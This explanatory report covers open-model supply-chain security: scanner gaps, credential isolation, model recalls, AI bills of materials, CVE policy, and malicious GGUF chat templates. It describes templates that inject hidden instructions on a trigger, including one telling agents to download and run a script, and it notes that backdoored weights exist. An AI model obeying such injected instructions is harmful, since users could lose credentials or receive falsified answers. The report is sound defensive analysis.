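A JSON file became dangerous here because of what Keras and Skops did after reading it, so a security team can't judge a model by its file format alone. Chat templates can exploit the loading software too. The fake Llama model's template was written to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. Templates can also do harm when the software has no flaw. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes three repositories with hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

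### How scanners decide

A scanner has to check a file without running it. Picklescan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, lists the functions a pickle would import and compares them with a block-list of dangerous ones. An attacker can get past it by finding a single dangerous function that isn't on the block-list. A complete list is hard to make because Python comes with thousands of functions, every installed library adds more, and some that look harmless can be made to do dangerous things.

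An allow-list, such as PyTorch's weights_only mode for pickles, rejects everything that isn't on it. It can stop a technique that nobody has seen before, but it also rejects harmless models that contain unusual objects, which tempts users to switch the protection off. An allow-list can also be too broad, as the Keras maintainers discovered when they trusted all of their own functions.

A second weakness of scanners is that the scanner and the loader are different programs and may interpret a file differently. When they do, the scanner can approve a file containing malicious code that the loader then runs. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. Later that year JFrog disclosed three flaws in Picklescan that let malicious files pass. Picklescan's maintainers can fix each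 of these errors, but they can't ensure that the scanner will read every future file exactly as every loader does.

To test what this means for Hugging Face users, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working examples of their six vulnerabilities, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. They did not try to disguise the examples. For comparison, they added Keras models with and without a Lambda layer, which lets a model include its own Python function. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result as the final label.

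| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras function presented as a layer | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras safe mode turned off from inside | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras older format | Yes | Unsafe |
| Skops format, two different flaws | Yes | Safe, both times |
| Pickle with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | Unsafe |
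| Keras with a harmless Lambda layer, two formats | No | Unsafe, both times |
| Keras without a Lambda layer, two formats | No | Safe, both times |

Combining scanners helped. Only Protect AI's scanner caught the Keras function presented as a layer, and two other scanners caught the pickle that Picklescan skipped because of its file name. The two "Safe" labels on harmful Skops files are the worst result in the table, because no scanner on the site supported the format, which Hugging Face itself had introduced. One scanner returned "not a model" and another "No issue", and Hugging Face labeled the files "Safe" on that basis.

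Such labels affect how safe people feel. Of 53 practitioners with experience of loading or sharing models, 39 told Digregorio and colleagues that they would be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with scanners. The word "safe" had a similar effect in Keras, where 44 of the 53 worried about the model running arbitrary code when safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the difference is large.

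### Reading a large scan

The biggest published scan comes from Protect AI, which sells one of the scanners on Hugging Face. By April 2025, the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Digregorio and colleagues cite these figures, along with a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face.

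The two numbers differ so much because they count different things. An "issue" can be a feature that would allow an attack, such as a Lambda layer, even if nobody has used it for one. Protect AI's scanner marked the harmless Lambda layers in the test as suspicious. The 51,700 is therefore better read as the number of models that need a closer look, and it can leave out malicious models.

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, 20 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag about 2,000, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be malicious. An engineer who has checked fifty of these warnings and found nothing may well ignore the next one, and some companies keep using models that a scanner has flagged.

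### Scanning, converting and isolating

The accountant's firm can rely on a hub's scan, run its own, convert models to a safer format, load them where malicious code can do little damage, or combine these.

| Control | What it can stop | What can still get through | Copies already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's scan | Known patterns in files people upload | New techniques, unsupported formats, code fetched later | Not covered |
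| Deployer's own scan | Known patterns, and any file type the deployer bans | Harmful code in a file type it allows | Covered wherever the deployer looks |
| Conversion to safetensors | Code in pickled weights | Custom Python code and library flaws | Covered once converted |
| Isolated loading | Theft of credentials and attacks on other systems | Misuse of data inside the isolated environment | Covered whenever they load there |

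A hub's scan is the only one of these controls that protects people who have never thought about the problem. It is also efficient against known malware, since a single scan serves every later downloader. Siddiq and colleagues found that in October 2025 Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with comprehensive automated scanning. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub had documented none, and OpenMMLab relied on people to review each contribution. A firm that gets the same model from another hub may therefore get no scan. The label also gives the firm little evidence, because it doesn't show whether any scanner could read the files.

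The firm can scan a model as fully as a hosted provider can, because it can examine exactly the files it will load. It can also rescan old copies when new detection rules come out. For example, JFrog published two YARA rules for the November campaign, which any deployer can run over its stored models.

But the firm's biggest advantage over the hub is that it can be much stricter. Hugging Face can't ban Python files without shutting out thousands of legitimate models. The firm needs only one model that reads contracts, so it can reject every repository that contains a pickle or needs custom code. That rule would have kept out both November models even if nobody had recognized them as malicious. If the best available model needs custom code, a programmer can read the code, and the firm can keep the approved version in its own storage.

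A program usually has to open a pickle to convert it, so if the pickle is malicious, the attack happens during the conversion. The firm should therefore convert the file using PyTorch's restricted mode, on a machine that it can erase afterward. It could instead download a version that somebody else has converted, but then it has to trust that person.

### Loading a model without credentials

Isolation limits what hostile code in a model could reach, so it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. It is often done with a container, which gives a program its own view of the file system and the network. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, is a stronger barrier because it doesn't share the host's operating system.

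An ordinary container would have done little against the November models, because their malicious code was written to steal the secrets that people put inside containers. The code collected environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and which often include passwords and keys. It also looked for the token that Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, often gives a program to identify itself to the rest of the system. The fake Mistral model also searched for settings for particular databases and message systems, which suggests that the attacker was targeting one specific model-serving platform.

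The firm can avoid this by keeping credentials off the model server. The application that employees use needs the password to the contract database, but the model server doesn't, because the application can fetch each contract and send the server its text. If the firm also withholds the Kubernetes token and any Hugging Face login, code hidden in a model will find none of these credentials when it searches the server.

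Many companies let their servers connect only to approved sites, and for a server that downloads models, Hugging Face is usually one of them. That restriction would not have blocked the November models, which sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository using an access token that the attacker had included in the code. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. The firm can go further and download the model on a separate machine, copy it to internal storage, and give the model server no internet access. This would also have prevented exploitation of CVE-2026-4372 through a repository on the public hub, because the server could not have fetched the attacker's code.

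Removing credentials also helps when the serving software itself is malicious. The Next Web (2026) reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting applications to models, in March 2026 and may have exposed 500,000 credentials. In April, a credential-stealing version of the PyTorch Lightning training package was available for 42 minutes. Scanning a model's files would not have detected either attack.

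Siddiq and colleagues want platforms to run untrusted custom code in isolation by default, and found none that did so comprehensively. A hub can do this only for models it runs itself. When the accountant's firm loads a model on its own server, either the firm has to set up the isolation or the developers of the loading software have to build it in.

Some risk remains in any case, because the model server has to read the contracts. Malicious code inside it can read them too, and could change a payment term in an answer. A trial run in an isolated environment won't necessarily reveal such code, because it can stay inactive until it detects the settings of the system it was written for. The firm should therefore keep the model isolated in daily use, not only during testing.

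## A flagged model still in use: inventories, warnings and recall

When a scanner marks a model as unsafe, the warning appears on the model's page, but people who already use the model may never visit that page again. For example, Protect AI's scanner flagged lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, a small model on Hugging Face that judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone. The scanner flagged it because its weights are in a pickle file that could run code during loading.

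Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that developers were still using this model in many places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared 594 times in 449 code repositories on GitHub. It was also in 82 apps on Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts applications that anyone can try, and other publishers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Five of the GitHub repositories distributed it in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

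Nobody can replace the sentiment classifier's file for all its users at once, as a hosted provider could for its customers. The maintainers of 449 repositories and 82 apps would each have to change their own code, and the publishers of the 24 derivatives would have to check their models.

The flag doesn't prove that anyone hid malicious code in the file, and Nguyen and colleagues report no attack through it. The danger to the 24 derivatives is also uncertain. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older, riskier pickle format. But fine-tuning software normally reads the original model's numbers into memory, adjusts them and writes a new file. A malicious instruction in the original pickle would run on the fine-tuner's computer but would not usually end up in the new file. Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of these 20 derivatives.

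### Tracing flagged models into other software

The sentiment classifier was one of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also checked which of the files' repositories produced installable packages, and searched the code of Hugging Face Spaces for the same names. They looked for derivatives using the base_model tag, where publishers can name the model they started from.

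| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Total uses | Uses of the sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories | 594 references in 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories | Container images from 5 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged | 24 derivatives |
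| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps | 82 apps |

Most flagged models did not appear on GitHub, and a few popular ones account for much of the use. The most common name in the results, found in 350 repositories, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face publishes for automated software tests. That model and the sentiment classifier together account for up to 16% of the 5,040 repositories. The classifier's 24 derivatives account for just over half of the downloads for all 419 derivatives (11,925 of 22,963). Repairing a small number of popular models would therefore remove a good deal of the exposure.

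A model's name in a program's code doesn't prove that the program ever loads the model, since the name may be in a comment or a list of options. But the search could not cover private code, and it missed programs that assemble a model's name while running. Nguyen and colleagues regard their totals as a likely minimum, which is reasonable for the number of places that mention these models. The number of places in real danger could be much lower.

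### Code that loads models without checking them

The researchers also checked whether developers verified a model before loading it. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and replaced each flagged model's name with the same marker. An analysis program then turned each file into a graph of how the code passes values from one step to the next. The researchers followed the marker through the graph to see what happened to the model's name between its first appearance and the command that downloaded or loaded the model.

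They then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. In some programs the name went directly into the loading command, and in others it first passed through variables or functions. Some programs checked a condition before loading, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns contained a hash comparison, a signature check or any attempt to clean the file.

This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, but not that they are absent, because the method detects frequent patterns and could miss a rare check. A company might also verify a model once, copy it to internal storage and load it from there with ordinary code.

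Nguyen and colleagues also identified 554 places where code loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported weakness, and judged that 553 of them lacked protection. But they counted code as unprotected if it left out a protective setting. Current versions of PyTorch and Keras turn those settings on by default, so some of this code would be safer on an up-to-date machine than the figure suggests. The 48 places that explicitly allowed a publisher's custom code are clearer cases, because a developer had to turn that permission on.

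### What a recall needs

Ordinary software has tools for finding faulty components. A project keeps a file that lists the exact version of every package it uses. Programs such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare that list with a database of known vulnerabilities and alert the maintainers to any match. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A program that loads a model flagged by a scanner does not normally show a warning.

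Suppose the accountant's firm runs a quantized copy of Northfield's contract-reading model. Northfield fine-tuned it from a general model, and somebody else converted it. A researcher now discovers that the general model's weights contain a backdoor. For the firm to find out and respond, it needs five things:

1. A stable identifier for the faulty model, which must specify the exact revision or file hashes, because people can rename a copy.
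2. A record of each parent. Northfield must have named the general model, and the converter must have named Northfield's.
3. An inventory that shows which models the firm runs and on which machines.
4. An advisory feed, meaning a regularly updated list of known problems that the firm's software can compare with its inventory.
5. An owner, someone at the firm with the authority to stop the model and the time to investigate.

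Recording parent models is especially hard because it depends on every publisher in the chain. If four in five publishers named the parent model, and each decided independently, both links in this chain would be recorded 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In a chain of five links, all five would be recorded only 33% of the time. A merged model has several parents, so its publisher has more to record.

Publishers supply the base_model tag on Hugging Face themselves, and they can leave it out or get it wrong. Only 3,765 of the 16,977 flagged models name a parent. Some of the others are presumably original models, but a program that reads tags can't distinguish them from derivatives with a missing tag. The study's 419 derivatives include only those whose publishers declared a parent. A signed record with the parent's file hashes would be stronger evidence of a model's origin.

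Even a complete family tree can't show that a derivative has the same fault. Further training might weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, and quantization also changes the weights. An advisory about the general model would therefore give the firm a reason to stop and test its copy, but would not prove the copy is dangerous.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials can hold several of these records in one place. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the libraries in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and information about training. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats. SPDX has an AI profile with extra fields for details such as how a developer trained a model and how much energy it uses. CycloneDX records a model's parent in a pedigree field, while SPDX records it as a relationship between two entries.

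Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information Hugging Face repositories contain. They ran a free generator from the security organization OWASP on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's page and files and produces a bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

The table shows what a bill for Northfield's invented model might contain. The last column gives the share of the generated bills in which the researchers found each field.

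| Field | Entry for Northfield's model | Use in a recall | Generated bills with this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | northfield/contract-reader | Finding the model in code and records | 100% |
| Version | The exact revision | Separating faulty copies from repaired ones | 100% |
| Package address | The hub, name and revision in one standard string | Letting programs match records automatically | 100% |
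| Supplier | Northfield | Knowing whom to contact | 99.99% |
| License | The terms for using and changing the model | Checking whether the firm may repair it | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | Two collections of contracts | Finding models trained on tampered data | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | Unreliable on scanned handwriting | Telling a known weakness from a new fault | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | Results of Northfield's own review | Deciding how urgent the problem is | 9.76% |
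| File hashes | 7c1e for the weights | Recognizing a renamed copy | Not reported |
| Parent model | The general model and its revision | Finding out that an advisory applies | Not reported |

The study's results do not include file hashes or the parent model, the two fields that matter most for tracing a fault. A bill of materials could therefore score highly in the study and still be of little use in a recall.

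The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and no bill scored above 68.7. Even that average is inflated, because every bill received 20 points for four required fields that mostly describe the document itself, such as the format version and a serial number. The generator also filled in a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

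Other results may reflect faults in the generator. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for intended use, although publishers often describe it on the model's page. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. The quality of the page still made a difference, as technical limitations appeared in 49% of the bills for models that listed both a paper and a dataset, but in only 7% for models that listed neither.

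The researchers checked whether fields had entries, not whether the entries were true. A program that reads a model's page will copy any false statements on it. Erfan and colleagues describe another tool, AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, software and file hashes during training and then signs the record. This gives later users better evidence, but the tool can't be applied to models that are already trained.

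The study also doesn't measure adoption, because the researchers generated all the bills of materials themselves. Nguyen and colleagues say the use of AI bills of materials to record security and provenance is still at an early stage.

The accountant's firm can generate a bill of materials for each model it runs, even if publishers haven't adopted them, and add the file hashes and whatever it knows about the parent models. It also needs its own list of the machines and applications that use each model, since Northfield can't know that. A hosted provider has to keep the same kind of inventory, but it can fill in every entry from its own records.

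### Whether a model flaw should get a CVE number

An inventory is useful in a recall only if it uses the same identifier as the warning. For ordinary software, this identifier is usually a CVE number, such as CVE-2026-4372 for the Transformers flaw. Security scanners look for these numbers, so a warning about a model flaw with a CVE number could reach many companies through tools they already use.

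*Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposed extending the CVE system to AI. The paper divided problems into two groups. Security flaws, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, would receive CVE numbers. One example is a model that reveals private information its documentation says it should protect. Harmful behavior outside the model's intended purpose, such as biased decisions, would count as a safety hazard and receive a number in a new catalog called CFE, for "common flaws and exposures".

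Under this proposal, a person who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the model's provider. The provider assigns a CVE number if it has the authority to, or can request one from the CVE program if it doesn't. If the provider refuses, that person can apply to the program directly. The provider also publishes statements in a format called VEX, which tell users whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. Northfield's converter could use a VEX statement to say that it has tested the quantized model and found no sign of the general model's backdoor.

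For safety hazards, a neutral committee would assign the numbers and a panel would settle disputes. Publishers would have to state in the model card what the model is for and which problems they don't intend to fix. This would give people who report hazards a clear standard, but it would also give publishers a way to avoid reports. In an example from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the publisher states in the card that the model has no protections and that prompt injections (inputs that trick it into following an attacker's instructions) are out of scope.

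NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It sets out two tests for when a CVE would be justified. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that most attacks on models fail both tests. For example, any language model can produce unwanted output if an attacker has unlimited attempts, so giving each model its own CVE would repeat the same fact thousands of times. The fix usually belongs in the application, which can limit access to the model and filter its input.

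NVIDIA also treats pickle attacks as a weakness in the software that loads the file. That is accurate, but it doesn't solve the recall problem. A CVE for an old version of PyTorch would help a company find computers that need an update. But to find every copy of a suspicious model, including copies on machines whose owners have turned off PyTorch's protection, the company needs an identifier for the file, which need not be a CVE.

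The two sides are closer on deliberately poisoned training data. NVIDIA accepts that a backdoored set of weights may deserve a CVE, because it is a specific file that people can identify and remove. In ordinary software, CVE-2024-3094 already identifies releases of the compression tool XZ Utils that contained a hidden backdoor. The general model in the example would fit this exception. NVIDIA still thinks signatures and other supply-chain controls often handle such cases better. These controls can help users avoid a bad file, but people who have already downloaded it also need a warning.

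The CVE program has been working on its own rules, and minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide from its AI working group that covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group said that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. According to *No CVE No Problem*, an article from the security vendor Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt that merely gets past a filter would generally not qualify for a CVE, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could.

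Other catalogs don't yet fill the gap. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, assigns its own identifiers to model flaws, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the existing disclosure system has little precedent for many machine-learning flaws, and that coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several systems.

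Companies accept reports of model flaws in their own products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a review of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that more than 80% of the policies that mentioned data poisoning or model extraction (copying a model through its answers) treated them as eligible. A hosted provider can fix such a flaw without giving it a public identifier, because its customers don't have to do anything. Users of an open model have to act themselves, so they need a public identifier even for some flaws that a hosted provider could fix quietly.

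### Reaching people who already have the model

A hub often can't contact people who downloaded a model, because anyone can download most public models without logging in. Some publishers, including Meta for its Llama models, require users to log in and share contact details first. That gives the publisher a list of people to warn, but it doesn't include anyone who got a converted copy from another account.

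According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face shows warnings on the model's page but doesn't pass them to the code that loads the model. They suggest adding the warning to Hugging Face's shared download function. Keras, TensorFlow and several other libraries use that function, so one change could reach users of all of them. The function could display a warning or block the download until somebody approves it.

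This would help with new downloads and with programs that contact the hub each time they start. It would not reach the accountant's firm if its model server has no internet access. The firm should therefore keep its inventory on another machine and compare it with new advisories there.

A hub can also remove the page, which is the right response to malware such as the fake Privacy Filter. Removing the sentiment classifier's page would be more disruptive, because programs that download the model when they start could fail. The flag alone also doesn't prove malice.

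In practice, users often warn one another. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a case in which attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. Developers noticed that the published package differed from its source code and warned others on GitHub. The main discussion drew more than 150 interactions, and users of other projects that depended on the package reported the miner there. People found the attack quickly, but a company would have learned of it only if someone there was following the right discussion.

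The same study used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub. Their number was growing much faster than that of formal CVE reports. The researchers read 753 of the discussions closely and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

The owner of a recalled model may therefore have no patch to install. If the only problem is a pickle file, the firm can convert the weights on an isolated machine and keep using the model. If the weights are bad, it has to switch to a different model, return to a revision that predates the fault, or wait for Northfield and the converter to redo their work. Some publishers are legally required to report serious flaws, but reporting a flaw does not remove the file from the firm's server.

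Before anything goes wrong, the firm should name a person responsible for each model and give them permission to switch it off. It should also decide how the accountants will read contracts while the model is unavailable. To rehearse, the firm can pick a base model from its inventory and time how long it takes to find and stop everything derived from it.

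## Malicious chat templates: the placement of input and output filters

A model with sound weights can still harm its users if someone has changed its chat template. Most people who run quantized models locally use GGUF, which packs the weights, settings and template into one file. Anyone can download a well-made GGUF model, replace the template and upload the result under a plausible name. The attacker doesn't have to train anything or break into the victim's servers.

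In November 2026 a researcher found malicious chat templates in real attacks on Hugging Face. These templates affect where filters should be placed because the harmful text enters a request after the input filter has run.

### What a template does with a request

Suppose an accountant at the firm asks its contract-reading model, "What is the payment term in this contract?" The firm's application sends the serving software a list of messages. The first is the system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions to the model, such as "Answer only from the contract." The second contains the accountant's question and the text of the contract.

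A language model works by continuing one long text, so the chat template has to combine the list of messages into that form. It goes through the messages in order, puts a marker before each to show whose message it is, and ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. The serving software then passes the assembled text to the model, and repeats the whole process for every request.

Publishers include a template because each model family has its own markers, and a model works properly only with the ones used in its training. Templates can also turn on a reasoning mode or list the tools a model may use. Most publishers write them in Jinja2, a template language with conditions and loops, so a template can produce different output when a message contains certain words.

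Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe an attack that uses only this ordinary ability. Let *m* be the conversation and *T*(*m*) the text that the original template produces from it. The attacker picks a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction, and writes a new template *T′*:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger, *T′*(*m*) is the hidden instruction followed by *T*(*m*).
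- Otherwise, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

For the accountant's firm, the trigger might be "payment term" and the hidden instruction might be to add 30 days to every deadline. When a question doesn't contain the trigger, the model receives the same text it would from the original template. The accountant sees only the question and the answer, but when the trigger appears, the template puts the hidden instruction before the firm's system prompt, where models are trained to give instructions the most weight.

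This differs from the fake Llama model's template, which was written to break out of the software that runs it. A similar flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let templates run code in llama-cpp-python, a library for using GGUF models from Python. Developers can fix such flaws by confining the template, but a confined template still assembles the model's input and can therefore add a hidden instruction to it.

### What each filter can see

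The firm's input filter checks the accountant's message, which contains a harmless question and contract, before the serving software receives it. The template adds the hidden instruction after this check, so a more accurate classifier in the same place would not catch it either.

An output filter checks the model's answer, and its usefulness depends on the attacker's goal. If the answer contains a command for the accountant to run, the filter can block it regardless of its source, because answers about contracts don't need to contain commands. But an answer of "60 days" when the contract specifies 30 looks like any correct answer, so the filter can detect the error only by checking the contract itself.

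The table follows the request through the firm's system and shows where a check could catch three kinds of attack.

| Check | What it reads | Wrong payment term | Command in the answer | Command for an agent to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's messages | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Filter on the assembled prompt | Everything the model will read | May catch the hidden instruction | May catch the hidden instruction | May catch the hidden instruction |
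| Output filter | The model's answer | Usually misses it | Can block it | Can block it if it also reads tool requests |
| Approval of commands | What the agent is about to run | Not involved | Not involved | Can stop it |

A hosted provider's requests pass through the same steps, but the provider chose the template and can inspect the assembled text. Its input filter relies on nobody hostile changing the text after the filter checks it. The accountant's firm can install the same filter, but it can't rely on this with a template that a stranger uploaded.

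### The first warnings

The security company Pillar Security described the attack publicly in July 2025. Its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* called the template layer a blind spot between the checks on users' input and those on models' output. It also warned that a repository's page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

Pillar had reported the problem in June to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running local models. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, both declined to treat it as a direct vulnerability and left it to users to vet the models they download. There is a reasonable technical case for that reply, since the software runs the template as designed and many legitimate templates add instructions, such as a default system prompt. But users can hardly vet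 a program they don't know is in the file, particularly if the page shows them a different one.

James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk then looked for such attacks in the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026, which included about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. For his survey, *Trust at Inference Time*, he fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read the template. He found nothing malicious and called the attack a "plausible but currently unexploited risk."

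*Canary*, an anonymous and undated web page about another scanner, claims to have found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. It deserves much less weight than Hodgkinson's survey, but both could be right if some of the 24 were researchers' demonstrations. People who study this attack upload test models, and anyone running a survey has to decide whether to count them.

### How reliably models obey

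Fogel and colleagues tested malicious templates on 18 models from seven families, using four kinds of serving software. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker, and this worked more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent.

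Accuracy dropped because the models were following an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions more reliably may also make it easier to exploit in this way. The result without the trigger is more worrying for a deployer, because if the accountant's firm tried the model on a hundred contracts and never used the trigger phrase, it would find nothing wrong.

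The researchers also tested agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The template's hidden instructions got past every prompt-injection defense tested from two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, over 3,868 episodes. Those defenses guard against hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, but an instruction in the template reaches the model as if it came from its operator. In tests with the agent programs BrowserUse and OpenHands, a malicious template led agents to leak credentials and put harmful code into software.

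Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The experiments show what models do once somebody has installed a malicious template and used the trigger, but they can't show how often this happens to real users. The Malspark scan in November gave the first evidence on that.

### Five repositories in November 2026

A researcher who signs as Düzgün runs Malspark, an open-source security project. On November 26 he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

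The headline's "victims" is too strong, since Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. The download total was 1,502 at the time of the scan, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), and two models accounted for most of the later increase. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports a total of 2,807, checked on November 28.

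Those two models came from Mir2k, the account that hid a Windows program at the end of its model files. GGUF makes this possible because the start of the file lists where each tensor begins and ends, and the serving software reads only those parts, ignoring anything after the last tensor. A safetensors loader would refuse such a file because the tensors must fill the file exactly. But Düzgün points out that safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so the format doesn't protect against hidden instructions.

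The attack worked only if the user copied and ran the command that a Mir2k model's altered template put at the start of each reply. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the hidden program. Once running, the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

Press accounts differ on what Mir2k uploaded and when. ThreatRoundup says Mir2k created the account's repositories on November 22, while KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says the two models were uploaded on November 22 and 24. Both can be true, because a publisher can create a page before adding files to it. 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says the files were completely clean at first, but Düzgün found that they contained the Windows program from the start. Only the templates were clean, until Mir2k rewrote them on November 26, after people had begun downloading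 the models.

Someone who approved the model after inspecting its template on November 25 would therefore have had to inspect it again after the update. The template is part of the GGUF file, so changing it changes the file's hash, and a deployer that compared hashes would have noticed the change.

The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for people interested in computer security. If the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive to download and run a script. The accountant's question about payment terms would have triggered this. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

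Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. That day, KIberblick found another copy of the timdedid model in Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. It identified the copy by comparing the SHA-256 hash that Ollama listed with the one in Düzgün's report, without downloading the model.

Automated scanning had not stopped any of this. Fogel and colleagues had already found that their malicious templates passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm about the Mir2k files in Düzgün's tests. KIberblick adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

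### Why the counts of templates differ

The surveys give very different numbers of templates, partly because they count different things. Pillar Security's later article, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, adds a fourth figure.

| Source | Date of count | Templates | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | January 2026 | About 50 | Unique templates left to inspect after grouping |
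| Pillar Security | January 2026 | About 2,600 | Distinct templates among quantized models |
| Fogel and colleagues | April 2026 | 3,130 | Distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories |
| Local Model Watch, on Malspark's scan | November 2026 | 572,184 | All templates the scan analyzed |

The largest number must include many repeats. A repository often offers the same model at several levels of quantization, and each GGUF file has its own copy of the template. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in those 180,000 repositories, or about ten per repository. A deployer therefore has to check the template in the file it will actually run, because a clean template in one file doesn't show that the others are clean.

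The number of distinct templates depends on how similar two templates must be to count as the same. An exact comparison, for example, counts a template as new if a converter has added a blank line. Hodgkinson removed duplicates and what he calls structural noise, which left about 1,200 records, and then grouped these into about 50 templates. Loose grouping produces a shorter list that is easier for a person to read, but it could hide an attack. According to Fogel and colleagues, a malicious change can add fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, so loose grouping might put the altered template with the harmless original.

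### False alarms in a hub-wide scan

Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and found five malicious ones, about one in 45,000. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would still produce 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226 false alarms, even though that false-alarm rate is a twentieth of the one in the earlier example of a hub's scanner. Of the 231 flagged repositories, 5 would be malicious, or about 2%. A hub that automatically removed everything its scanner flagged would take down about 45 harmless repositories for each malicious one.

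Somebody therefore has to read the flagged templates. Düzgün's five are those left after a manual review removed security tests and research samples. Many repositories share the same template, so the hub could reduce this work by scanning each distinct template once. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Fogel's 3,130 templates would produce about three false alarms, which one person could check in a morning. The real number could well be higher, because a scanner is probably more likely to wrongly flag rare templates than common ones. A mistake about a popular template could flag thousands of repositories at once, but the reviewer would only have to correct it once.

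The accountant's firm runs only one model, so it can read that model's template whether or not a scanner has flagged it.

### Comparing and replacing the template

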